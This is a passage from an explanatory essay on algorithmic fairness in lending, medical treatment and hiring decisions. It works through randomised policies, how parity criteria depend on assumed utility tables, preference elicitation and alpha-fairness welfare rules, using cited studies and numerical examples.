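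Gupta and colleagues ran a further test on the synthetic credit data, varying the ratio of the lender's gain from a repaid loan to its loss from a default. The results fit the corollaries better than their proofs would suggest. When the gain was no larger than the loss, randomising did not help. When it was larger, the benefit to the egalitarian planner grew steadily with the ratio, whether or not the parties were aligned, while the maximin planner benefited noticeably only when they were misaligned. The test covers a single artificial population, so it supports the corollaries only as rules of thumb. By this rule, a bank that earns 10 on a loan of 100 and loses all 100 on a default should not expect randomising to help.

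### When fixed rules are enough

For expected utilities averaged over whole groups, a lottery helps when the lender cannot set a separate rule for each group, cannot use both upper-bound and lower-bound rules, or lacks finely graded scores. These gains are consistent with the theorem of Wilms and Heitz, who let the lender randomise in any way and still find only deterministic threshold rules on the Pareto frontier. Their lender has none of these three limitations.

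A shared cut-off doesn't let the lender treat the groups differently. In the opening example, a lender that could do so would approve the best 50 applicants in group B and about 53% of the best 50 in group A. This would close the gap and earn a profit of 517, whereas the coin toss earned 420 and left a gap of 0.95. The lender still needs a small lottery because the 50 applicants in group A have identical scores. If their scores differed slightly, a higher cut-off for group A could replace the lottery.

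The cut-offs and sigmoids of Gupta and colleagues always favour people with higher scores, so they exclude upper-bound rules. When the clinic had to lower group 1's expected utility to 0.07, it gained 0.08 per group member with a lower-bound rule and 0.23 with an upper-bound rule. Treating a random 28% of the group would give patients the same expected utility and the clinic a gain of 0.12, which is more than with the best lower-bound rule but only about half as much as with the upper-bound rule.

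The public fund lacked the third. If its scores had distinguished between the 20 good applicants in each group, it could have lent to the best ten in each. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a similar example for statistical parity. Scaled to 80 people, it has one group of 40 who all have a 75% chance of a positive outcome, and another group of 40 in which 20 have a 50% chance and 20 have none. A deterministic rule has to accept all or none of the first group, so it can equalise the acceptance rates only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone. Either way, it makes 40 wrong decisions on average. Accepting a random half of the first group and the 20 people with a 50% chance in the second also equalises the rates, but makes only 30 wrong decisions on average.

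When many people share the same score, very little randomness is needed. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate fair rule needs to randomise at no more than one score in each group. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, show a similar result without any fairness requirement. For every performance measure that never falls when the classifier corrects a mistake, including measures that are not affine in the four shares, the best rule randomises at no more than one score, and only if a sizeable share of people have exactly that score. The theorem of Wilms and Heitz also allows for such randomness, because their proof sorts people into narrow bands by score and the band containing the cut-off may have an approval rate between 0 and 1.

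This explains much of the pattern in the experiments. Randomising greatly raised the hypervolume for shared policies on three of the five datasets, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for group-specific policies on every dataset except German Credit. In the synthetic data, everyone has the same utility table and the researchers used the true probabilities, so the small remaining gains most likely come from the coarse grid of cut-offs and the lack of upper-bound rules. On German Credit the theorem doesn't apply, because the lender's gain depends on the size and length of each loan.

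### Objections to deciding by lot

Gupta and colleagues want lenders and regulators to see how much a lottery would improve fairness before deciding whether to accept one. They note that institutions already use lotteries, for example to break ties. But a lender that used one would have to explain it clearly, justify when it applies and let auditors check it. Auditing is harder than with a fixed rule, since an auditor can't tell from a single refusal whether the lender followed its policy. Agarwal and Deshpande add that someone who applies twice may get two different answers. An applicant could keep applying until they were approved, and the lender's actual approval rates would then no longer match its policy.

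Group-specific lotteries also raise a legal difficulty. One of the German Credit policies in the paper applies an almost fixed cut-off to one gender and a much softer boundary to the other, so chance matters far more for the second group. Gupta and colleagues suggest shared sigmoids as a middle ground, because these ignore group membership and give people with similar scores similar chances. Shared sigmoids give a worse trade-off between profit and fairness, however. On four of the five datasets, they had a much lower hypervolume than even the deterministic group-specific cut-offs, and on the fifth, German Credit, they reached 0.31 against 0.63.

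It also matters who is subject to randomised decisions. Some older methods equalise error rates by randomly choosing members of the group that has fewer errors and replacing the decisions made about them. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that this harms one group without helping the disadvantaged one, and that the harm falls on people chosen by chance, including those whose cases were clear. Gupta and colleagues propose avoiding the second problem by randomising only for applicants whose outcome is highly uncertain. The first problem remains whenever randomising closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

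In all these arguments, a lottery is a way to get better averages. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend lotteries for a different reason in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They argue that a lottery gives everyone with a claim a chance, and so respects the claims of people who end up with nothing.

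## How much depends on the numbers in the utility table?

Most of the calculations so far used the borrowers' table of 10, −5, −1 and 0, which Hertweck and colleagues made up as an illustration. A real regulator would have to defend such numbers, and mistakes in them can hurt the people the regulator wants to protect. Choosing a parity criterion instead doesn't avoid the problem, because each criterion comes with assumptions about the table.

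### Equal treatment that makes both groups worse off

Baumann and colleagues give the example of an expensive new drug that cures cancer but causes serious side effects in some patients. Y = 1 means that a patient would not have side effects. They measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a standard measure in which one DALY is a year of full health lost to early death, illness or disability. In their made-up table, a patient cured without side effects loses nothing ($v_{11} = 0$), an untreated patient loses 0.4 ($v_{01} = v_{00} = -0.4$), and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8 ($v_{10} = -0.8$).

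For a patient with a chance $p$ of avoiding side effects, the expected gain from treatment is $0.4 - 0.8(1-p) = 0.8p - 0.4$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%. Because of the costs, the hospital also wants to treat only patients whose $p$ is above 50%. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. Someone who sees treatment as a benefit might therefore demand equal treatment rates.

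Baumann and colleagues argue that this would probably make both groups worse off. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. In the majority, 45 have a 90% chance of avoiding side effects, 15 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. In the minority, 30 have a 90% chance, 15 have a 40% chance and 55 have a 20% chance. If the hospital's own gain from treating a patient is proportional to $p - 0.5$, its best equal-rate policy is to treat 45 patients in each group.

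| Policy | Majority treated | Minority treated | Majority's expected utility | Minority's expected utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 50% | 60 | 30 | −0.244 | −0.304 | 0.060 |
| Equal treatment rates | 45 | 45 | −0.256 | −0.316 | 0.060 |

Fifteen majority patients miss a treatment that would probably have helped them, and fifteen minority patients get one whose expected effect is harmful. Each group loses 1.2 years of healthy life in total, and the gap between the groups does not change. A maximin planner would keep the original policy because it already gives each group the highest expected utility possible.

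The result depends on how bad the side effects are. If treatment with side effects has a utility of $-b$ instead of $-0.8$, a minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding them has an expected gain of $0.4 - 0.6b$ from treatment, which is positive when $b$ is below 0.67. With $b = 0.5$, equal rates would raise the minority's expected utility by 0.015 and lower the majority's by 0.030. So a planner who wants to help the minority needs to know whether $b$ is below 0.67, which may be hard to tell for a new drug.

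### Stricter parity, fewer approvals

Stricter parity can lower welfare even when a positive decision benefits everyone who gets one. Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a positive decision. They studied support vector machines, which separate likely positives from likely negatives with a boundary, chosen to keep people well away from it on the correct side where possible. The fairness constraint sets a tolerance for how strongly people's distance from the boundary may vary with their group, and a smaller tolerance makes the constraint stricter.

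Hu and Chen calculated how each person's classification changes as the tolerance shrinks. Over some ranges, a stricter constraint makes the classifier worse for the decision-maker without changing anyone's classification. At certain tolerances someone's classification flips, and in some cases that person loses a positive decision while nobody gains one. They conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the stricter of two constraints violates the Pareto principle, a basic axiom of welfare economics under which a planner should find one option at least as good as another if everyone affected does.

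Hu and Chen also tested this on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. A stricter constraint generally gave women more positive classifications and men fewer, but the trend was uneven, and at some points both groups lost. They suggest that someone who cares mainly about welfare might prefer a tolerance of about 0.045 to a stricter one of about 0.015.

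The theorem shows that stricter parity can be worse for everyone, not that it usually is. The constraint is a convenient substitute for parity, since it limits a covariance rather than the difference in approval rates. But any constraint that limits only the difference also allows outcomes that are worse for everyone. For example, approval rates of 35% and 33% are closer together than rates of 50% and 40%, but they are worse for both groups if approval is a benefit.

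### Protecting the wrong group

A regulator usually doesn't know people's utilities and has to assume them. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) shows what can happen when the assumption is wrong. In its example, each of two groups contains three equally common types of borrower. Their chances of repaying are 75%, 75% and 25% in group 0, and 100%, 0% and 0% in group 1. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 67%. Two thirds of group 0 and one third of group 1 get loans.

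Everyone in the example values a loan equally, whether or not they can repay it, so group 1 is worse off because a smaller share of its members get loans. But the regulator assumes that only repaid loans have value and demands equality of opportunity. By this measure group 1 is better off, because all its repayers get loans and only 6/7 of group 0's do. The bank could equalize these rates by lending to the 25% type in group 0, but it is cheaper to refuse some of the reliable borrowers in group 1. The share of group 1 with a loan then falls from 1/3 to 2/7, which widens the gap between the groups.

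The regulator's mistake was misidentifying the worse-off group. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the same group is worse off under both the assumed and the actual utilities when the bank follows its own policy, then equalising the assumed utilities cannot harm that group. The cheapest way for the bank to comply is to equalise them at a level between the two groups' original utilities. It does this by lending more to the worse-off group, and everyone in that group who would have received a loan still gets one.

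This proof assumes that nobody should expect a loan to harm them. Ben-Porat and colleagues say that their results also hold without this assumption, but the drug example is a counterexample. In that example, the minority is worse off by both the treatment rates and the health table, but equalising the treatment rates lowers the minority's expected utility from −0.304 to −0.316. The hospital still treats every minority patient it treated before, but the additional treatments do harm.

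When the assumption holds, and each assumed utility is within a factor $\alpha$ of the true one, the theorem implies that equalising assumed utility will help the disadvantaged group if its assumed utility was less than $1/\alpha^2$ of the other group's. For example, if it was half, every entry in the table could be wrong by a factor of up to about 1.41 and equalising would still help.

### Small gaps in rates, large gaps in utility

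Regulators often accept rates that are almost equal. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, prove that almost equal rates don't limit the gap in expected utility between groups unless the utilities themselves are limited. The gap is a sum of differences in probability, each weighted by a utility, so if any difference is not zero, a large enough utility can make the gap arbitrarily large.

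When the stakes are limited, they derive an upper bound of $3\varepsilon K$ on the gap. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the groups in any of three quantities: the share of granted and repaid loans, the share of correct refusals, and the approval rate. Each quantity is multiplied by a difference between table entries, and $K$ is the largest of these three differences. For the original lender, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $K = 15$, so the bound is 6.75, about three times the actual gap of 2.20. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' four shares is 0.20. Multiplying this by the difference between the highest and lowest entries, 15, gives a tighter bound of 3.00.

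In one of Fadina and Schmidt's examples, a college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. Of those admitted, 90% finish their degree in the first group and 70% in the second. If a degree is worth 170,000 and everything else is worth 0, the average applicant in the first group is 27,200 better off. If those who don't finish also have 60,000 in debt, the gap is 36,800. Even admitting everyone from the second group would leave a gap of 3,400 without the debt and 16,600 with it. The college could close the gap only by raising the second group's completion rate or admitting fewer people from the first group.

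### Defending parity on other grounds

Parity may serve aims other than welfare. Hu and Chen acknowledge that a gap between groups can be objectionable in itself, and that reducing it may sometimes matter more than how well off the disadvantaged group is. Someone might also think a public hospital should treat both groups at equal rates to show that it values them equally. The falls in expected utility don't refute these views.

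The numbers do measure how much healthy life would be lost under parity. In the drug example, a defender of equal treatment rates would have to argue that equality is worth losing 1.2 years of healthy life for every 100 patients in each group. People who support parity because they think it helps the disadvantaged group can't use this defence, since parity lowers that group's welfare here. The defence is most convincing when people have a claim to the decision itself, as with the right to vote.

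### Where the numbers could come from

The numbers are easier to choose in health care, because researchers already use measures such as the DALY to compare very different conditions. Money is also convenient, since earnings and debts are easy to observe, but the same amount can matter more to a poorer person. If welfare equals the natural logarithm of wealth, for instance, losing 60,000 lowers it by 1.39 for someone who has 80,000 but by only 0.16 for someone who has 400,000. Fadina and Schmidt note that a utility function could account for differences in wealth, but they leave this to future work.

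Another option is to ask people, as in the imagined dialogue behind the borrowers' table. In that example, Baumann assumes everyone wants a loan of the same size at the same interest rate, so four numbers are enough.

People find it hard to put numbers on such things, though, and may find it easier to choose between two options. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for working out a person's values from their choices between pairs of classifiers. For the borrowers' table, the part of a group's expected utility that depends on the policy is $11p_{11} + 5p_{00}$, and the best cut-off is 5/16, so finding the person's preferred cut-off also gives the ratio of 11 to 5. The method needs few questions because it repeatedly halves the range in which the cut-off could lie.

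Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try the method on people. Ten participants compared the results of different systems for diagnosing cancer and chose the one they would want their doctor to use. The weights they revealed varied greatly. One participant's choices implied that a missed cancer was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while for two others the figure was about 31. (The higher figure is imprecise. The search stopped when the weight was known to within about 0.016, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 63.)

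Each participant then made 15 more choices, and the weights correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of them. Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare this with, and random comparisons may include many easy ones. When asked directly how much worse a missed cancer was, no participant could give a figure with full confidence. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that choices work better than direct questions, but it also left them without an independent figure to check the weights against.

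*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* adapts the method for people who also care about gaps between groups. It measures how a person trades off small changes around several starting points, then combines the answers into a quadratic function. This function estimates how much errors and each gap matter to the person, and how they balance accuracy against fairness. The method needs close to the fewest questions possible, but so far all the respondents have been simulated. It also estimates a planner's view of fairness rather than what a decision is worth to the people affected.

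### What choices between policies leave open

Hiranandani and colleagues point out that a constant in the utility formula doesn't affect which classifier is best, so their method doesn't estimate it. The constant can be ignored when choosing a policy for one group, but it can affect comparisons between groups because it depends on how many people in each group would repay. Under the borrowers' table, it is −2.6 for group A and −3.4 for group B.

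The three tables below are equivalent for choosing a policy for a single group, because in all three a repayer gains 11 from a loan and a defaulter gains 5 from a refusal. The group utilities are for the lender's original policy.

| $v_{11}$, $v_{10}$, $v_{01}$, $v_{00}$ | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −5, −1, 0 | 4.10 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| 0, −5, −11, 0 | −1.90 | −2.10 | 0.20 |
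| 0, 0, −11, 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

With the second table, which counts only the harm from wrong decisions, the gap between the groups almost disappears. With the third table, group B is better off. So a regulator could know all of the borrowers' preferences between policies for their own group and still not know which group is worse off.

To find out, the regulator would have to ask about gambles between the four situations themselves. In the borrowers' table, for example, being refused a loan one would have defaulted on is as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of a repaid loan and a two-in-three chance of a default. Enough questions like this would determine all four values, except for the choice of zero point and unit.

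### A test of linear utilities

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared linear utilities with more complicated ones on real choices. Their paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studies how to combine many people's preferences when training an AI system. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as how long a kidney patient has been waiting. To check this, they added a squared term for each feature, so that an extra year of waiting could count for less after ten years than after one. For each person, they fitted both models to some of the answers and tested them on the rest.

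| Choices about | Answers per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | Welfare lost by assuming linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| AI responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The quadratic model was clearly better only for kidney allocation, where it improved predictions for 56 of 77 people. For AI responses, it was right more often, but its probabilities were worse overall. The last column shows how much welfare a planner would lose by acting on the linear model if the quadratic one were correct.

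These results concern linearity in the features of the options, which, as with loan amounts, is separate from linearity in probabilities. Participants only chose which of two patients should get a kidney, so their answers don't show how people value chances and aren't evidence for the affine-utility assumption.

In the kidney data, people gave a different answer 6.9% of the time when the same question came up again. No model of a person's values could predict those repeated answers more than 93.1% of the time, so a utility table with several decimal places would give a false impression of accuracy.

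### Comparing utilities between groups

Even perfect data on choices would determine each person's utilities only up to a shift and a change of scale, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The shift and scale can be different for each person, so choices alone can't provide the common scale needed to compare groups.

A planner who uses the same utility table for both groups has already assumed a common scale. Gupta and colleagues allow the tables to differ, and Baumann and colleagues mention a reason for this from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. With separate tables, someone has to decide explicitly how a unit in one group's table compares with a unit in the other's.

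If two groups have equal expected utilities, shifting or rescaling both groups' tables in the same way keeps them equal, but changing only one group's table may not. Under the original policy, repayers in both groups have an expected utility of 7.25, but doubling only group B's entries raises its repayers' expected utility to 14.50.

Rescaling can also create equality. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe "relative welfare", a common practice in economics that divides each group's utility by the highest level the group could reach. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The lender's original policy gives group A 0.45 and group B 0.30. The highest possible levels are 0.60 and 0.40, so both groups have a relative welfare of 0.75. Ben-Porat and colleagues obtain equality of opportunity as a comparison of whole groups in this way. Using relative welfare amounts to the moral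 judgement that group B has no complaint about having fewer members who can repay.

Adding the same number to every entry in the utility table changes the ratio of the groups' expected utilities, even when both groups have the same table. Baumann and colleagues mention this ratio as an alternative to the difference for measuring inequality. Under the original policy, the ratio is 0.46 with the borrowers' table, but 0.84 with 10 added to every entry. If a rule required the worse-off group to have at least 80% of the other group's utility, the policy would fail with the first table and pass with the second. Ratios of approval rates don't have this problem, because an approval rate of zero always means that no one is approved. Ben-Porat and colleagues can use ratios of utilities in their test because they set the value of a refusal at zero for everyone.

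Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and Kevin Roberts, in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980), worked out which comparisons different rules require. The main distinction is between comparing levels (who is better off) and comparing gains (whether one person gains more than another loses). For the rules in this framework, the requirements are as follows:

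| Rule | What the planner must be able to compare |
|---|---|
| Highest total utility | Gains, but not levels |
| Exact equality | Levels |
| Smallest gap | Levels and gains |
| Maximin | Levels |
| Prioritarian, with extra weight $k$ on the worse-off group | Levels and gains |
| Sufficientarian | Each group's level with the minimum |

A planner who maximises total utility can therefore add a different constant to each group's table without affecting the choice of policy. For the other rules, the constant must be the same for all groups, and a sufficientarian must also add it to the minimum. Maximin depends only on how the expected utilities rank, so in principle one could apply any increasing function to all of them. But applying a curved function to the table entries themselves would change the averages and could change which group is worst off.

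Some versions of prioritarianism require even more of the numbers. A planner might add up the square roots of the groups' utilities, as in Liang and Lu's approach, instead of giving extra weight to whichever group is worse off. In the earlier example, moving ten loans from group A to group B changed the groups' utilities from 4.10 and 1.90 to 3.64 and 2.04. The sum of the square roots falls from 3.40 to 3.34, so this planner opposes the move. If the planner first subtracts 1.8 from every entry in the table, the sum rises from 1.83 to 1.85, and the planner supports it. A rule like this therefore makes sense only if the zero point has a real meaning, such as a life barely worth living.

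### Checking whether the numbers matter

Since the numbers will always be uncertain, a planner should find out which conclusions depend on them. This is easy under the affine-utility assumption, because the effect of each entry on the gap is just the difference between the groups' shares. Under the original policy, the gap is

$$0.15v_{11} - 0.15v_{10} + 0.05v_{01} - 0.05v_{00} = 0.15(v_{11} - v_{10}) - 0.05(v_{00} - v_{01}).$$

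Group B would be better off only if the difference in utility between the two kinds of refusal were more than three times the difference between a repaid loan and a default. With the other entries unchanged, the utility of a wrongful refusal would have to drop from −1 to below −45. Anyone who accepts that defaulting is much worse than repaying can be fairly confident that group A is better off.

The planner should also vary several entries at once. Fixing two of them, say $v_{11} = 10$ and $v_{00} = 0$, sets the scale. Suppose a default could plausibly be worth anything from −10 to −2, and a wrongful refusal anything from −5 to 0. The gap is linear in the entries, so its extremes occur at the ends of these ranges, and four calculations are enough to find them. The gap ranges from 1.55 to 3.00. The 95% confidence interval for the original table, 0.67 to 3.73, is wider, so in this case data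 on more applicants would reduce the uncertainty more than a more precise table would.

An analyst can also account for uncertainty about the shares and the values together. Fadina and Schmidt calculate an upper bound on the gap by using the highest plausible probabilities for the better-off group and the lowest for the other. This choice gives an upper bound when all the weights in their formula are positive. For a negative weight, the analyst has to use the opposite ends of the ranges. Repeating the calculation for each extreme table gives a bound that covers both kinds of uncertainty.

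If the tables might differ between groups, the planner can vary their relative scale. Suppose being refused a loan one would have defaulted on is worth 0 in both groups, but every other entry for group B is $s$ times group A's. Group A still has the higher expected utility as long as $s$ is below about 2.16.

A conclusion about which group is better off can be robust even when the choice of policy is not. Moving ten loans from group A to group B changes group B's expected utility by

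$$0.04(v_{11} - v_{01}) - 0.06(v_{00} - v_{10}),$$

which is 0.14 under the borrowers' table. It becomes negative if a default is worth less than about −7.3 instead of −5. If a default is worth −8, the move lowers group A's expected utility by 0.34 and group B's by 0.04. It would still narrow the gap, so an egalitarian planner would favour a policy that made both groups worse off. A maximin planner would now oppose the move.

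When plausible tables disagree like this, the planner can compare how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a maximin planner thinks a default has a utility of either −5 or −8. If the planner moves the loans and the true value is −8, the worst-off group loses 0.04. If the planner leaves the loans where they are and the true value is −5, the group misses out on 0.14. Unless −8 is much more likely than −5, moving the loans is the better choice.

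## What is lost by treating everyone with the same decision and outcome alike?

Suppose four applicants would all repay a loan, but the lender can only make two loans. A loan is worth 10 to each of the first two applicants and 2 to each of the others, and a refusal is worth 0 to everyone. Whichever two the lender approves, half the applicants get a loan and repay it, and half are refused a loan they would have repaid. But total welfare is 20 if the lender approves the first two applicants and 4 if it approves the other two.

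As with the small and large loans earlier, welfare is affine in the policy but isn't a function of the four shares.

### A table that changes with the policy

An analyst can still describe each policy with a utility table, but the entry for a repaid loan is then only an average over the people who happen to be in that situation. Let $v_{11}(X)$ be the value of a repaid loan to an applicant with features $X$, and let $\pi(X)$ be the probability that the lender approves them. The entry is

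$$\bar v_{11}(\pi) = \frac{E[\pi(X)\,v_{11}(X) \mid Y=1]}{E[\pi(X) \mid Y=1]} = E[v_{11}(X) \mid Y=1] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi(X),\, v_{11}(X) \mid Y=1)}{E[\pi(X) \mid Y=1]}.$$

The first term on the right is the average value of a loan to everyone who would repay, which is 6 in the example. The second term depends on whether the lender tends to approve the repayers who value a loan most. It is +4 if the lender approves the first pair and −4 if it approves the second, so the entry is 10 or 2. The entry is 6 only if approval is uncorrelated with the value of the loan among repayers.

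A table estimated under one policy can therefore be badly wrong about another. Suppose the lender approves the first pair, and an analyst surveys the borrowers and enters 10 in the table as the value of a repaid loan. The lender then proposes three loans instead, one to a member of the first pair and two to the second pair. Using the table, the analyst would predict that total welfare will rise from 20 to 30, but it will fall to 14.

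Gupta and colleagues let the lender's gains and losses depend on an applicant's features, but make the applicant's utility depend only on the decision and the outcome. At 10% interest, the bank in the earlier example would approve a three-year loan but not a one-year loan for an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying. Approved borrowers will therefore tend to have longer loans than applicants in general. If longer loans are also worth more to borrowers, a fairness rule that brings in more one-year borrowers will lower the average value of a repaid loan to borrowers.

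### Unequal lives behind equal averages

Even if everyone with the same decision and outcome had the same utility, comparing group averages would leave out most of the inequality between people. Under the lender's original policy, the gap in average utility between groups A and B was 2.20, and the variance of utility was 29.59 within group A and 31.49 within group B. If the groups are equally large, the variance across all applicants is 31.75, and the gap between the group averages accounts for only 1.21 of it. Closing that gap without changing the variance within either group would therefore remove only about 4% of the total variance.

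Some of this inequality may be acceptable, since much of it is between people who repay and people who would default. But in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) object that most fairness criteria treat inequality as legitimate if it reflects "merit", which in practice means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. An employer who predicted productivity perfectly and hired for profit would be fair by these criteria, however unequal the results. Kasy and Abebe propose asking instead how an algorithm changes the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

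In one of their examples, workers come from two equally large groups. Productivity is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in the first group, and 1 or 2 in the second. Each worker's welfare equals their productivity, plus 1 if they have a job. The employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1, so the average productivity of those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The difference violates predictive parity. To comply with a law requiring parity, the employer stops hiring people in the second group whose productivity is 1. Both averages are now 2, but a quarter of the population has lost a job and nobody has gained one. The variance of welfare rises from about 1.23 to 1.61.

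Comparing average welfare instead of average productivity would not have alerted an egalitarian planner. The second group's average welfare goes from 0.25 above the first group's to 0.25 below it, so the absolute gap stays the same, and all the additional variance is within the second group. But a maximin planner would have seen the worse-off group's average fall from 2.25 to 2.

Kasy and Abebe also estimated how different COMPAS scores would affect the number of days defendants spend in jail. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. The first lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The second matches perfect prediction, with the maximum score for everyone who went on to reoffend within two years and the minimum for everyone else.

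| Scores | Average days, Black defendants | Average days, white defendants | Gap | Range of the middle half of all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next, and perfect prediction satisfies it completely. Moving from the actual scores to perfect prediction barely changes the gap between the groups, but it more than doubles the range of the middle half. A planner who looked only at group averages would miss this wider spread.

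The estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics but different scores are otherwise comparable, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The system in the last row is also extreme, because it gives every reoffender the highest possible score. Some of the increase in inequality may come from that rather than from better prediction.

### Giving more weight to people who have less

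One response is to give some people's gains more weight, as in the weighted average of Rosenfeld and Xu. In the example of the four applicants, a planner might give the second pair a weight of 6 if, for instance, they were much poorer. Their total would then rise from 4 to 24, and the planner would prefer to lend to them.

Weights like these can also come from a general rule about inequality. If the planner maximises the average square root of welfare, a small gain to someone whose welfare is 4 counts half as much as the same gain to someone whose welfare is 1. The square root is one case of a family of rules called alpha fairness, which engineers use to share capacity in telecommunications networks. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, apply it to decisions about individuals. If person $i$ has utility $u_i$, social welfare is

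$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i .$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is total utility. As $\alpha$ rises, the worse-off count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters. Unlike the patterns of justice discussed so far, the rule applies to individuals, not groups.

Suppose the two applicants who would gain 10 from a loan already have a utility of 30, and the two who would gain 2 have a utility of 1. Lending to the first pair gives utilities of 40, 40, 1 and 1, and lending to the second gives 30, 30, 3 and 3. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an equivalent version of the formula that makes such results easier to compare. It gives the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it:

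| $\alpha$ | Lend to the pair who gain 10 | Lend to the pair who gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average utility) | 20.50 | 16.50 |
| 0.5 | 13.41 | 12.99 |
| 1 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| Infinite (worst-off person) | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The preferred pair changes when $\alpha$ is about 0.55. At $\alpha = 1$, the preference depends on each person's percentage gain, which is 33% for the first pair and 200% for the second.

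The result depends on the zero point, as it did with the sum of square roots. Alpha fairness requires positive utilities, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if any are zero or negative. But adding 100 to every utility in this example would make the planner prefer the first pair again at $\alpha = 1$.

When everyone shares one utility table, applying a curve to the utilities only replaces the table's four values with four others, as in the earlier COMPAS example. Here the curve does more, because people with the same decision and outcome differ in how well off they already are and in how much they would gain.

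### When does alpha fairness produce parity?

Chen and colleagues asked whether a planner who cares about individual welfare would arrive at equal rates across groups. In their model, a limited number of people can be selected for a benefit such as a loan or a job interview. Members of a protected group start with lower utility than everyone else, and the gain from selection is spread evenly over a range within each group. For any $\alpha$, the best policy chooses the people whose selection adds most to social welfare.

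Chen and colleagues found that a fairly low $\alpha$ often leads to statistical parity. In one scenario, the gain from selection ranges from 0.2 to 1 in the protected group and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the other. If 60% of people are selected overall, the two groups' selection rates are equal when $\alpha$ is about 0.83. At $\alpha = 1$, a common benchmark, the planner typically selects a larger share of the protected group than of the other. They conclude that statistical parity is often a modest demand once one takes welfare into account.

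The exception is when selection harms some people, as when a borrower defaults on a mortgage and loses their home. In another scenario, selection would make a third of the protected group worse off. Alpha fairness never favours selecting these people, so no $\alpha$ produces parity when the overall selection rate is 80%.

Chen and colleagues' conclusions about the other criteria are less general. When the number of people selected equals the number qualified, equality of opportunity and predictive parity each hold only if the planner selects exactly the qualified people in both groups. They therefore argue that in this case neither criterion reflects any concern for fairness beyond accuracy. But their model assumes that, within each group, the planner selects all the qualified people before anyone unqualified. Real lenders make mistakes in both directions. The lender in the earlier example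 approved defaulters and refused repayers in both groups.

The model also has only two groups. *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes alpha fairness as a way to reach a desired degree of parity across several groups at once. In general, that parity can only be approximate, because $\alpha$ is a single number and each additional group adds another condition to satisfy.

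In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) say a major advantage of their approach is that it doesn't require choosing which groups to protect. They tested it by dividing a limited fund among applicants from the German Credit data. An ordinary model classified 82% of older applicants as good risks but only 70% of those under 35. When they maximised total utility, older applicants got a larger share of the money they had requested than younger applicants did. Maximising the sum of logarithms ($\alpha = 1$) made the shares more equal, even though the rule ignored age.

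This is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and Hooker define an applicant's utility as the size of the loan, $d_i$, times the predicted chance of repayment, $\hat p_i$. Since

$$\sum_i \log(\hat p_i d_i) = \sum_i \log \hat p_i + \sum_i \log d_i,$$

and the lender can change only the second sum, the best policy ignores the predictions. It gives everyone the same amount, up to what they asked for. The requests were random numbers unrelated to age, so the gap between the age groups was bound to shrink.

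### More detailed tables

Baumann and colleagues mention two extensions. The smaller one gives each group its own table, which can correct for differences in how well off the groups were to begin with.

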